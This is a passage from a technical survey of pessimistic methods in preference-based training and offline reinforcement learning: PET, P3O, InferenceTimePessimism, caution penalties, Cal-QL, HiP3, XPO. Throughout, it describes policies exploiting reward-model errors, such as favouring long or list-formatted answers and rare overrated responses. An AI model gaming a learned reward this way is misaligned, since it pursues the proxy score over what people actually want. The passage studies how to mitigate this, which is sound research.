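Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model pessimistic before any policy training. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. Sample 64 responses to a prompt from a supervised language model and keep the one with the highest score.
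2. Adjust the reward model to reduce

0.1 × [score of that response − score of a reference response] + Bradley-Terry loss.

Suppose the winning response scores 5 and the reference response scores 2. If few comparisons support this 3-point lead, the reward model can shrink it and still predict the human choices just as accurately, but if many do, shrinking it would raise the Bradley-Terry loss.

Best-of-N sampling makes it easy to optimize the policy for a given reward function r. Among all policies that choose from N samples using some reward function, the one that uses r itself has the highest average r. Each update therefore needs only sampling, without an inner round of policy training.

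Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee like that of Liu and colleagues, but only relative to other best-of-N policies. Their theorem does not assume convexity, though it seems to need it, because PET also chooses a reward function before the policy. Suppose Huang and colleagues' example had a third candidate that greatly overrates the safe response. Best-of-N sampling with this candidate gives the safe response, which the data cover well, so the theorem implies that PET does at most slightly worse. But the third candidate fits the data poorly, and the other two remain tied. If N is large enough to find the rare responses, PET may still choose the wrong one.

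The main experiment used TL;DR summaries, with 1-billion-parameter policies and reward models. The 32-billion-parameter language model Qwen 2.5 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. The improvement was about 10 points with best-of-16 but less than 3 with best-of-128.

The next table shows the results of PPO, with each policy's KL divergence from the reference model in parentheses.

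| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 (9.2) | 7.2 (192.6) |
| After PET | 36.0 (11.6) | 40.8 (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model failed badly, while training on the PET model gave the best result in the table. This is good evidence that a pessimistic reward can replace the KL penalty on this task. It also shows that a large KL divergence does not by itself mean poor quality. But PET beat the standard method, ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, by only 0.6 points, so its summaries were not clearly better. In direct comparisons with six other methods, PET with unpenalized PPO won between 50.1 and 72.0 percent of the time.

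It is also unclear why PET's protection extends so far. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the model that supplies the samples, so PET corrects scores on responses fairly close to that model. PPO then reached a divergence of 114 from the reference model. The theorem does not cover PPO, and success at that distance depends on how well the corrections generalize to very different responses.

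A second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model that labeled the training comparisons also scored the outputs, so the true reward was known.

| Task | PPO with KL penalty | DPO | RPO | chi-PO | PET, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate | 40.2 | 38.8 | 34.0 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Film reviews, positive sentiment | 91.8 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 92.8 | 98.3 |

PET's lead is larger on film reviews. RPO did worse than DPO on both tasks, which conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results for larger models.

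The abstract of a later version, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, adds that the ordinary reward model favored long responses, while the one fine-tuned with PET showed little of this bias. If best-of-64 sampling often selects long responses that the comparisons don't strongly support, PET will lower their scores.

### Pessimism about preferences

The methods so far assume that each response has a reward, which is false when preferences are circular. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to a preference function p(y, y′), the probability that people prefer response y to response y′.

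Gupta and colleagues show that pessimism can go wrong when it means choosing the policy with the highest win rate against the strongest opponent under the worst plausible preference function. Suppose response 1 always beats response 2, and nobody has compared response 3 with either. If the policy always gives response 1, its worst-case win rate is 0, because the opponent can give response 3 and it is plausible that response 3 always wins. If the policy gives responses 1 and 3 half the time each, its worst-case win rate is 25 percent, which is the best possible. The pessimistic policy therefore gives the untested response half the time, whereas pessimism about rewards eliminated it in the earlier example.

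Their solution is to restrict the opponent to policies that the data cover. In the example, the opponent can then use only responses 1 and 2, and always giving response 1 guarantees a win rate of at least 50 percent. In general, the learned policy's true win rate against any covered policy is at least

½ − 2√(Cε),

where ε limits the average disagreement among plausible preference functions on pairs from the data, and C sets how far a covered policy may depart from the data. With C = 4 and ε = 0.0001, the win rate is at least 46 percent. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues' negative result for general preferences, because the guarantee says nothing about opponents outside the data.

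The practical algorithm, pessimistic preference-based policy optimization (P3O), trains a policy and a preference model together. In each round, it

1. samples responses from the policy and from an opponent, which is a moving average of past policies, optionally mixed with the policy that produced the data;
2. updates the policy to win more often, with a KL penalty;
3. updates the preference model to make the policy win less often, with a penalty for departing from the original preference model on pairs like those in the data.

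PRPO is the same algorithm with a Bradley-Terry reward model in place of the preference model. Both algorithms maximize an upper bound on the original pessimistic objective. A policy can score well on an upper bound and still do badly on the objective, so the guarantee does not extend to either algorithm.

Gupta and colleagues tested the methods on TL;DR summaries with a 770-million-parameter policy and on helpful dialogue with an 8-billion-parameter policy. They compared the methods with DPO, REINFORCE (a simple policy-gradient algorithm) and Nash-EMA, which also uses a preference model but no pessimism. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the judge.

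On summarization, P3O and PRPO had the highest win rates over the reference model, and their win rates did not decline with further training, while DPO's declined substantially. Summaries from P3O and PRPO stayed about as long as the preferred ones in the data, whereas the other methods produced longer ones. REINFORCE exploited length even though it stayed closer to the reference model in KL divergence than P3O and PRPO did.

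On dialogue, P3O and PRPO beat DPO and REINFORCE, but Nash-EMA did about as well as P3O and PRPO against the reference model and beat both in direct comparisons. Answers from Nash-EMA and REINFORCE were 40 to 50 percent longer than those from P3O and PRPO. Nearly all of REINFORCE's answers were formatted as lists, as were more than half of Nash-EMA's. When Gupta and colleagues asked Gemini to value conciseness as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO did much better than Nash-EMA.

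An adversary may limit the policy's use of lists, which Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles failed to do, because it searches for a preference model that gives the policy's current outputs low scores. In their dialogue data, lists were no more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, so a model that does not reward lists could fit the comparisons about as well as one that does.

Gupta and colleagues did not test the restriction on the opponent in these experiments. They left the data policy out of the opponent's mixture because it was similar to the reference model. They tested the restriction only in small problems with three responses and 500 comparisons, where it worked well when the rarely sampled response was bad, but methods without pessimism could do better when that response was good.

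### Computation, assumptions and judges

| Method | Extra computation | Assumptions of the guarantee | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | one more term in the DPO loss | Bradley-Terry preferences, a convex set of rewards, data that cover the comparator | GPT-4 |
| PET | 64 samples per prompt while correcting the reward model | Bradley-Terry preferences, data that cover the comparator, best-of-N policies only | Qwen 2.5; the labeling model for film reviews |
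| P3O and PRPO | training a second model alongside the policy | data that cover the comparator, an exact solution of the max-min problem | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

RPO takes the least compute because it needs no reward model and no sampling, but it also has the weakest evidence of a benefit. PET and P3O take more compute, but they can find high-scoring responses that are missing from the dataset and lower their scores. RPO affects such responses only indirectly, by making the preferred responses more probable.

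Language models judged the outputs in all these experiments, and their biases can change the ranking. With Mistral, adjusting for length reduced RPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 from 3.7 to 2.1 points. On dialogue, the ranking of P3O and Nash-EMA depended on whether the instructions to Gemini, the judge, mentioned concise answers.

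## Pessimism when choosing among sampled responses

Pessimism can also improve best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. As N grows, results often improve at first and then worsen, because larger samples include rarer answers, on which the reward model is less reliable. Ensembles reduce this problem but require several reward models. Two newer methods, InferenceTimePessimism and caution, each use only one.

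### Why more samples stop helping

Suppose a language model gives a good answer to a question 10 percent of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it at 0.8. One time in 10,000, the language model gives a worthless answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at 1. All other answers have a reward and a score of 0. The table shows how often best-of-N returns the good answer.

| N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
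|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer returned | 10% | 65% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With 100 samples, the good answer almost always appears and the overrated one usually does not. With 10,000, the overrated answer appears 63 percent of the time, and it is chosen whenever it appears.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general bound with the same two effects. For a given prompt, let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's own answers. Let C be the comparator policy's average ratio of probabilities, as in the analysis of chi-PO. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and N is not too small, the loss of best-of-N relative to the comparator is at most of order

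C log(1/ε)/N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks because a larger set of samples is more likely to include an answer as good as the comparator's. The second term grows because best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it is under the language model. The average ratio of these two probabilities is then at most N, so the average error is at most ε√N.

Even with the best choice of N, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves order ε. If ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The best N also depends on C and ε, which differ between prompts and are usually unknown.

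Best-of-N does better when the comparator's largest ratio is small, as well as its average ratio. The largest and average ratios are equal when answers are either right or wrong and the comparator keeps only the right ones. For example, if 20 percent of the language model's answers are right, the comparator makes each of them 5 times as likely. In this case, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

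### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N, N controls both the amount of search for good answers and the risk of choosing overrated ones. Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, controls the two separately. N sets the amount of search, and a second parameter, β, limits how far the distribution of returned answers can move from the language model's own.

The method aims to sample from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, which is

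π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × max{0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β}.

Here π_ref is the language model, r is the learned reward, and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ are never returned. Above λ, an answer's weight, which is the factor multiplying π_ref, grows in proportion to its score minus λ. The method has three steps:

1. Draw N answers, score them, and find the λ for which their weights average 1. This only requires sorting the scores.
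2. Compute M = (R − λ)/β, where R is the highest possible reward. No answer's weight can exceed M.
3. Draw answers again, accept each one with probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted.

In the example, β = 0.05 gives a λ of about 0.30. The good answer becomes 10 times as likely as before, and the method returns it about 99.9 percent of the time. The overrated answer becomes 14 times as likely, but the method still returns it only about 0.14 percent of the time, and it stays rare however many samples are available. On average, the method accepts one draw in 14. The same kind of sampling with a KL penalty could need on the order of e^(1/β) draws, or 485 million at this β.

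Once N exceeds roughly 1/β times a logarithmic factor, the loss is at most of order

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to ε√C, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Only the comparator's average ratio has to be moderate. The bound does not contain N, so the guarantee still holds as N grows. Performance can still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

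The guarantee assumes that the reward model is accurate on average over the language model's own answers to that prompt. The best β also depends on unknown quantities, so developers have to tune it.

### Most useful with a weak reward model

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The table gives results for N = 8,192 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to the language model's ordinary answers, not the difference in percentage points.

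| Reward model | Llama 3B, best-of-N | Llama 3B, pessimism | Mistral 7B, best-of-N | Mistral 7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −4.4 | 5.2 | −12.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 11.5 | 14.4 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 27.4 | 27.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 30.5 | 29.7 | 63.7 | 53.2 |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism turns a loss into a small gain. With the strongest, it reduces the gain for Mistral. Huang and colleagues also plotted the scores of a third language model's right and wrong answers to one question. ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer, so picking the highest-scoring answer from a large enough sample would always give a right one, and pessimism would only make the choice worse.

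The comparison also favors InferenceTimePessimism because it uses the best β but fixes N at a large value. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N performed about as well. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being scored only as right or wrong, a setting in which their theory predicts best-of-N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference when graders also judge the reasoning.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead adjusts the amount of pessimism for each prompt. The paper argues that very high scores are worth searching for when they are extremely rare (a light tail), but are more likely to be errors when they are more common (a heavy tail). The method estimates how heavy the tail is from the sampled scores and makes its selection rule more pessimistic when the tail is heavier.

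### A simpler limit, judged by win rate

The case against best-of-N also depends on how we measure success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the win rate, which is how often the returned answer beats one sampled directly from the language model. It measures the reward model's error by how often the reward model misranks two such samples. By these measures, best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The examples where best-of-N does badly rely on rare answers with very high rewards, and the win rate counts each of those as only one win.

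Best-of-N can still get worse when N is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore suggest choosing at random from the N/M highest-scoring samples. With N = 10,000 and M = 50, this means choosing from the top 200. In the example, those 200 would include about one copy of the overrated answer, so the method would return it about 0.5 percent of the time. Raising N further does not increase that risk, because the method makes no answer more than about M times as likely as it is in a single sample.

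This rule is easier to implement than InferenceTimePessimism, and Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared method's loss in win rate can exceed this rule's by any factor. However, M still needs tuning. Sriraman and Block expect developers to keep using ordinary best-of-N when performance doesn't need to hold up at large N.

### Caution: penalizing unfamiliar answers

InferenceTimePessimism treats two equally likely answers with the same score identically, even if one looks much stranger than the other. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead estimate how unfamiliar each answer is. Their method reverses a technique from online reinforcement learning, in which a program earns a "curiosity" bonus for reaching states that a network predicts badly. A large prediction error suggests that the state is new. Caution uses the error as a penalty:

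r(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

T(x, y) is a vector from an intermediate layer of the reward model, and P(x, y) is a smaller network's prediction of that vector. The double bars give the length of the difference, and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. The smaller network trains on ordinary answers from the language model, so it should predict the vector well for such answers and badly for unusual ones. Its training needs no human labels or correct solutions.

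In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers and an OASST reward model scored them. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on answers to at most 5,000 GSM8K questions, then tested it on new GSM8K questions, on MATH-500, which contains harder math problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, which covers many kinds of reasoning. They scaled the rewards and penalties to have the same variance. The table gives the highest accuracy for any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, both in percent.

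| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution raises accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points and beats the best result for the reward alone, at any N, by 3.3 points. Accuracy with caution still declines slightly, from 82.6 to 81.1.

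### Better rewards or more typical answers?

On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone beats the combination. At N = 512 on BIG-Bench Hard, the penalty alone scores 22.1 and the combination scores 11.0. A lower confidence bound is meant to correct a useful but imperfect estimate, but in these cases ignoring the estimate worked better than correcting it. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model relies on misleading patterns when problems are much harder than those it was trained on, while the penalty keeps selecting familiar kinds of answers.

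The penalty also accounts for most of the gain on GSM8K. Selecting by the penalty alone gives 8.8 of the 9.6 points at N = 512, and adding the reward gives the other 0.8. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues weighted the penalty by λ and the reward by 1 − λ, and varied λ. Accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5 percent at λ = 0.2 and 79.8 percent with the penalty alone. It was highest, at 81.0 percent, at λ = 0.8, where the penalty has four times the weight of the reward.

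Typical answers differ from unusual ones partly in their format. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final answer on a marked line at the end. In one example, a long, wrong solution without that line ranked first among 1,000 answers under the reward model, and caution moved it to 996th. In another, caution moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty alone "would at least filter out the incorrectly formatted responses".

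Format may also explain the reward model's score of 1.7 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of these questions are multiple choice, so random guesses would do much better. The reward model tends to score long answers higher, and the experiments limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so many of the selected answers may have been cut off or formatted in a way the grading program could not read. Choosing at random among complete, correctly formatted answers would show how much of the gain comes from format, but Yu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

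The penalty contains some information specific to the reward model. When the target features came from a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent. But this does not show that the penalty measures errors in the reward, because the reward model's features may just represent format and style better than random ones do.

Another test makes it harder to interpret the penalty as a measure of uncertainty. Predictors with the same architecture as the reward model had about half the prediction error of simpler ones but gave lower accuracy (78.4 to 80.2 percent, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent). Yu and colleagues suggest that these more flexible predictors also became good at predicting unusual answers. The size of the penalty therefore depends on the predictor's design as well as the reward model's reliability.

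Their theory covers a simplified case in which answers are normally distributed vectors and rewards are linear. The learned reward is correct in some directions and wrong in others, and the predictor trains only on answers that do not vary in the wrong directions. The predictor's error therefore measures how far an answer extends in the wrong directions. If the learned reward's errors have the same variance as the true reward, ordinary best-of-N achieves about 71 percent of the best possible gain at every N, while best-of-N with caution approaches 100 percent as N grows.

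However, true reward never falls under best-of-N in this model, so the model does not reproduce the decline in the experiments. In the experiments, the predictor also trained on answers from the same language model that wrote the candidates. If the language model often gives a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, the predictor learns to treat such answers as normal.

### Comparing the two methods

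InferenceTimePessimism limits how much more likely each answer can become, because the reward model could be wrong about any of them. Caution has no such limit. In the opening example, caution would eliminate the overrated answer if its features looked strange enough. If they looked ordinary, caution would still return it 63 percent of the time at N = 10,000, compared with 0.14 percent for InferenceTimePessimism at β = 0.05.

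InferenceTimePessimism needs no extra network or access to the reward model's internal layers. It can need a second set of samples, although Huang and colleagues reused the first set in their experiments. Caution requires training the predictor once and running it on every candidate, which adds about as much computation as scoring with the reward model.

Yu and colleagues also compared caution with the chi-squared method on GSM8K, and caution maintained its performance better as N grew. Combining the two was about as stable as caution alone. The test favors caution because it used a weak reward model on a task where typical answers are mostly right.

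InferenceTimePessimism can reduce accuracy when the reward model is good, as it did for Mistral with ArmoRM. If a language model solves a problem only 5 percent of the time, using an approach it rarely takes, the penalty will favor typical wrong answers over the correct ones. Some pessimistic methods in control similarly favored behavior close to the data, and they earned good scores without informative rewards because staying close to the data happened to be a good policy.

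## Online training after conservative offline training

Pessimism suits a fixed dataset because no new data will correct an overestimate. If training continues online, the program tries the actions it overestimates, and the results correct those estimates. But it avoids the actions it underestimates, so those errors can last. Very low value estimates can also make a good policy deteriorate when online training begins.

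### Good options that are never tried

The three-armed bandit from the section on lower confidence bounds shows the first problem. Arm C always gives a reward of 1 but has only 20 recorded pulls, so the LCB rule picks arm A, which averages 0.8. As play continues, A's lower bound rises toward 0.8, while C's stays at 0.68 because the rule never pulls C.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds the margins instead of subtracting them, so it first pulls arm B, which has a true mean of 0.5 but gave a reward of 1 on its only recorded pull. If each new pull of B gives 0.5, the rule switches to C after four pulls and returns to B only occasionally. The table shows the total loss compared with always pulling C.

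| Rounds | LCB | UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 4 |

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, prove that this pattern is general. Over T rounds, LCB's worst-case loss is of order T/√n_min, where n_min is the number of records for the least-recorded arm, while UCB's eventually grows only as √(KT) for K arms. But LCB is safer in the short run when the records are uneven. With 9,999 records of one arm and one of the other, its worst-case loss in a single round, relative to the behavior policy, is about 0.01, compared with about 1 for UCB, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the records are spread evenly over the arms, UCB does at least as well for any number of rounds.

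Their own algorithm moves between the two rules by keeping an exploration budget. It pulls UCB's choice only if, with high probability, it can still keep its total reward above a benchmark slightly below what LCB guarantees. Rounds in which it plays safe add to the budget, and it also counts the remaining rounds, since it could play safe in those too. In the example, with its main setting α at 1, it starts with A if six or fewer rounds are planned and with B if seven or more are. Its guarantees are close to the better of LCB's and UCB's at every point, but they cover only bandits.

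### Values on the wrong scale

With neural networks, online training can also damage what the policy has already learned. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained several offline methods on a task in which a robot arm picks up an object, then continued training online. CQL, which lowers the values of unseen actions, began online training with a success rate of about 50 percent. Its performance then fell sharply and took many trials to recover. As it recovered, its value estimates rose rapidly to a realistic scale.

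Suppose the offline policy's action is worth 50, but CQL estimates its value at 5. During online training, the agent tries a worse action and learns that it is worth 20. Since 20 is more than 5, the agent switches to the worse action. It switches back only after it has corrected its estimate for the original action.

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) prevents this by stopping CQL's penalty at the value of a known policy, usually the behavior policy. Let V_b(s) be that policy's value in state s. In CQL's lowering term, Cal-QL replaces Q(s, a) with

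max{Q(s, a), V_b(s)}.

Once Q(s, a) falls below V_b(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the loss. If the behavior policy is worth 30 in the example, the good action therefore keeps a value of about 30, and discovering an action worth 20 does no harm. The program can estimate V_b from the rewards that followed each recorded state, without bootstrapping.

The loss in each online round splits into two parts:

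V* − V(π) = [V* − max Q] + [max Q − V(π)],

where V* is the optimal value and V(π) is the current policy's true value. Pessimism keeps the second bracket small. Calibration limits the first to V* − V_b, which is small only if the behavior policy is nearly optimal. Nakamoto and colleagues derive their bound on the total loss from this split, and its advantage over earlier bounds is clearest for nearly optimal data.

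The next table gives average scores on 11 tasks involving mazes, a simulated kitchen and object manipulation.

| Method | Before online training | After |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 |
| CQL, then no penalty online | 42 | 29 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 50 | 69 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 |

CQL and Cal-QL started at about the same level, so nearly all of Cal-QL's advantage came from the online phase. The difference was very large on the task of turning a pen in a robotic hand, where CQL fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. Removing the penalty when the online phase began made results worse, which suggests that the scale of the values was a bigger problem than pessimism.

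Calibration matters most when the data are narrow. In a maze with varied data, CQL and Cal-QL performed similarly, and Cal-QL's limit on the penalty almost never took effect. With data from a controller that always followed the same route, CQL's performance dropped and did not recover, while Cal-QL's did not drop. All these experiments used the same task offline and online.

### Keeping several degrees of pessimism

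*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained offline on a learned model of the environment, each with a different balance between high predicted reward and low uncertainty. After further training online, the most pessimistic policy did best if the task was unchanged, but the most optimistic one did best if the dynamics and rewards had changed. The same reversal appeared in four settings with different robots and data. A developer who does not know how much the task will change therefore cannot choose the right balance in advance.

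The proposed method, HiP3, postpones the choice by training a pool of policies offline with two separate objectives, predicted reward and a certainty score that falls as the model's uncertainty rises. It then tries them on the new task and keeps the best few. At each online step, a contextual bandit algorithm selects one policy for the current state, with a bonus for policies whose rewards are still uncertain, and HiP3 trains only that policy further. The next table gives average scores on 12 locomotion datasets after 100,000 online steps. The changed tasks have different gravity, friction, noise and rewards.

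| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| MBPO, no offline training | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |

MBPO learns a model of the environment from scratch and still beats Cal-QL on average, so some of HiP3's lead over Cal-QL probably comes from using a model. HiP3's pool of policies also helps, since HiP3 outperformed a single-policy version in all 12 changed settings. In four of those settings, HiP3 averaged 82.1, compared with 62.6 for a pool trained on fixed weighted sums of the two objectives.

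HiP3 does not always outperform Cal-QL, which scored 109.6 to HiP3's 79.3 on the Walker2d medium-expert dataset with an unchanged task. HiP3 also uses extra trials on the new task to select its initial candidates, although using offline estimates instead lowered the four-task average only to 78.4. Its performance still drops at the start of online training, so it does not fully solve the problem Cal-QL addressed.

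### Reversing the sign of the supervised term

Online preference training collects judgments on the model's new responses. Online DPO repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, has people or another model compare them, and trains on all the comparisons so far. It has no mechanism to seek out unusual responses.

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), Xie, Foster and colleagues prove that online DPO can be extremely slow. Their example has two responses, and the reference model very rarely produces the better one. For β below about 0.087, online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best KL-penalized reward for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. That is only about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01.

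Their method, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss:

DPO loss + α × average of log π(y₀ | x),

where y₀ is a response sampled from the reference model. Each round compares such a response with one from the current policy. The supervised term in regularized preference optimization (RPO), described earlier as a form of pessimism, has a minus sign here and makes baseline responses more probable. XPO makes them less probable, which moves probability to other responses.

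The formula for DPO's implicit reward shows why this is optimism. Rearranged, it gives

β log Z(x) = r(x, y₀) − β log[π(y₀ | x)/π_ref(y₀ | x)].

The left side is the highest value any policy can reach under the reward r after the KL penalty. Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards, so we can set the average reward of the baseline responses to zero. Making those responses less probable then raises the left side. Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO therefore favors one under which this value is high. If the value is an overestimate, new comparisons can correct it.

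In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, the only comparison favored a over b. The policy trained with RPO always chooses a. If a came from the reference model, XPO lowers the probability of a while the DPO loss keeps b below a, so probability moves to c. People can then judge c in the next round. Without a restriction, this would continue until a had almost no probability, so the theory assumes a limit on the ratios between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities.

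Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, write both cases as a single loss:

Bradley-Terry loss − s × α × highest value under r,

with s = 1 online and s = −1 offline. In their bandit simulations, the optimistic version lost slightly more than ordinary maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run, much as UCB does compared with LCB.

XPO's guarantee depends on how well the best possible dataset could cover all the candidate policies, so the reference model need not produce good responses often. The coefficient measuring this coverage is at most 2 in the two-response example. The bound on the loss shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds but grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum of its objective, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as β shrinks.

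The evidence from language models is limited. Three rounds of XPO, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 29.4, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the extra term. The scores on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift such scores by 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain both differences.

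Exploration also requires reliable new labels. In this experiment, a preference model made the comparisons instead of people. If a policy explores responses that such a model wrongly favors, more comparisons from the same model will reinforce the error.

### Conservative DPO and later overoptimization

Many developers follow offline training with reinforcement learning against a fixed reward, and the best offline model is not always the best starting point. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found that after identical reinforcement learning, reasoning models with stronger supervised training could end up significantly worse than those with weaker training. They attribute this to a mismatch between the offline data and the responses of the policy being optimized, an explanation that does not involve pessimism.

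Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative offline training leads to more overoptimization during later online training. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β. They then trained each version online on GSM8K math problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. The reward models had also learned from UltraFeedback and stayed fixed during online training, so the policy produced new responses but received no new human judgments.

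To measure overoptimization, they divided the learned reward and the accuracy on GSM8K each by its starting value, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over training. The table also shows how much the reward models' scores differed.

| β in DPO | Total positive gap | Standard deviation among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
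| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high β lowers the policy's entropy, which concentrates its responses in a narrow region where the reward models disagree. In their account, online training then exploits the disagreement by finding responses that some of the models overrate.

Their measurements give little support to the start of this chain. Entropy after DPO was almost the same in all three versions, between 0.81 and 0.82, and it rose slightly during online training in the most conservative one. The paper states that entropy cannot rise with β, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite. In fact, entropy can rise or fall as β grows. In the first section's example of a rare, overrated response, the optimal policy gives that response almost every time at β = 0.1, so entropy is lower there than at β = 0.5. As β grows further, entropy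 falls again because the policy moves back toward the reference model, which nearly always gives the other response.

The most conservative policy's responses were also the closest to the reward models' training data, where the models should be more reliable. Disagreement rose with β, but this does not show that low entropy caused the rise or that the disagreement caused the larger gap.

The gap is hard to interpret. It was negative for most of the training, meaning that accuracy had grown more than the learned reward, relative to their starting values. At β = 0.310 it reached about −3 million, most likely because this run's measured accuracy started at zero. The formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and if that constant is about 0.00000012, an accuracy of 36 percent becomes a ratio of 3 million. The positive gap would then come almost entirely from moments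 when accuracy was zero, so the low total of 31.1 may not mean less overoptimization.

Even if the totals are sound, three runs are very few. The rank correlation between β and the gap is 1.0, but three values can be ordered in only six ways, so an increasing order would arise by chance one time in six, and a perfect order in either direction one time in three. The reported p < 0.05 is therefore wrong. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also fit a three-parameter curve to the three points and use it to derive a recommended β of about 1.08, though they acknowledge that such a curve fits exactly by construction.

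The runs also differed in their online training, because the weight of the penalty for moving away from the DPO model was proportional to β. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of the two phases. A clearer test would use the same online penalty for every version and repeat each run several times.

Finally, β in DPO weights a KL penalty and does not measure uncertainty about the reward. Raising it discourages every departure from the reference model, including departures that many comparisons support. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about methods that lower the reward only where data are scarce, such as reward-model ensembles with a variance penalty.
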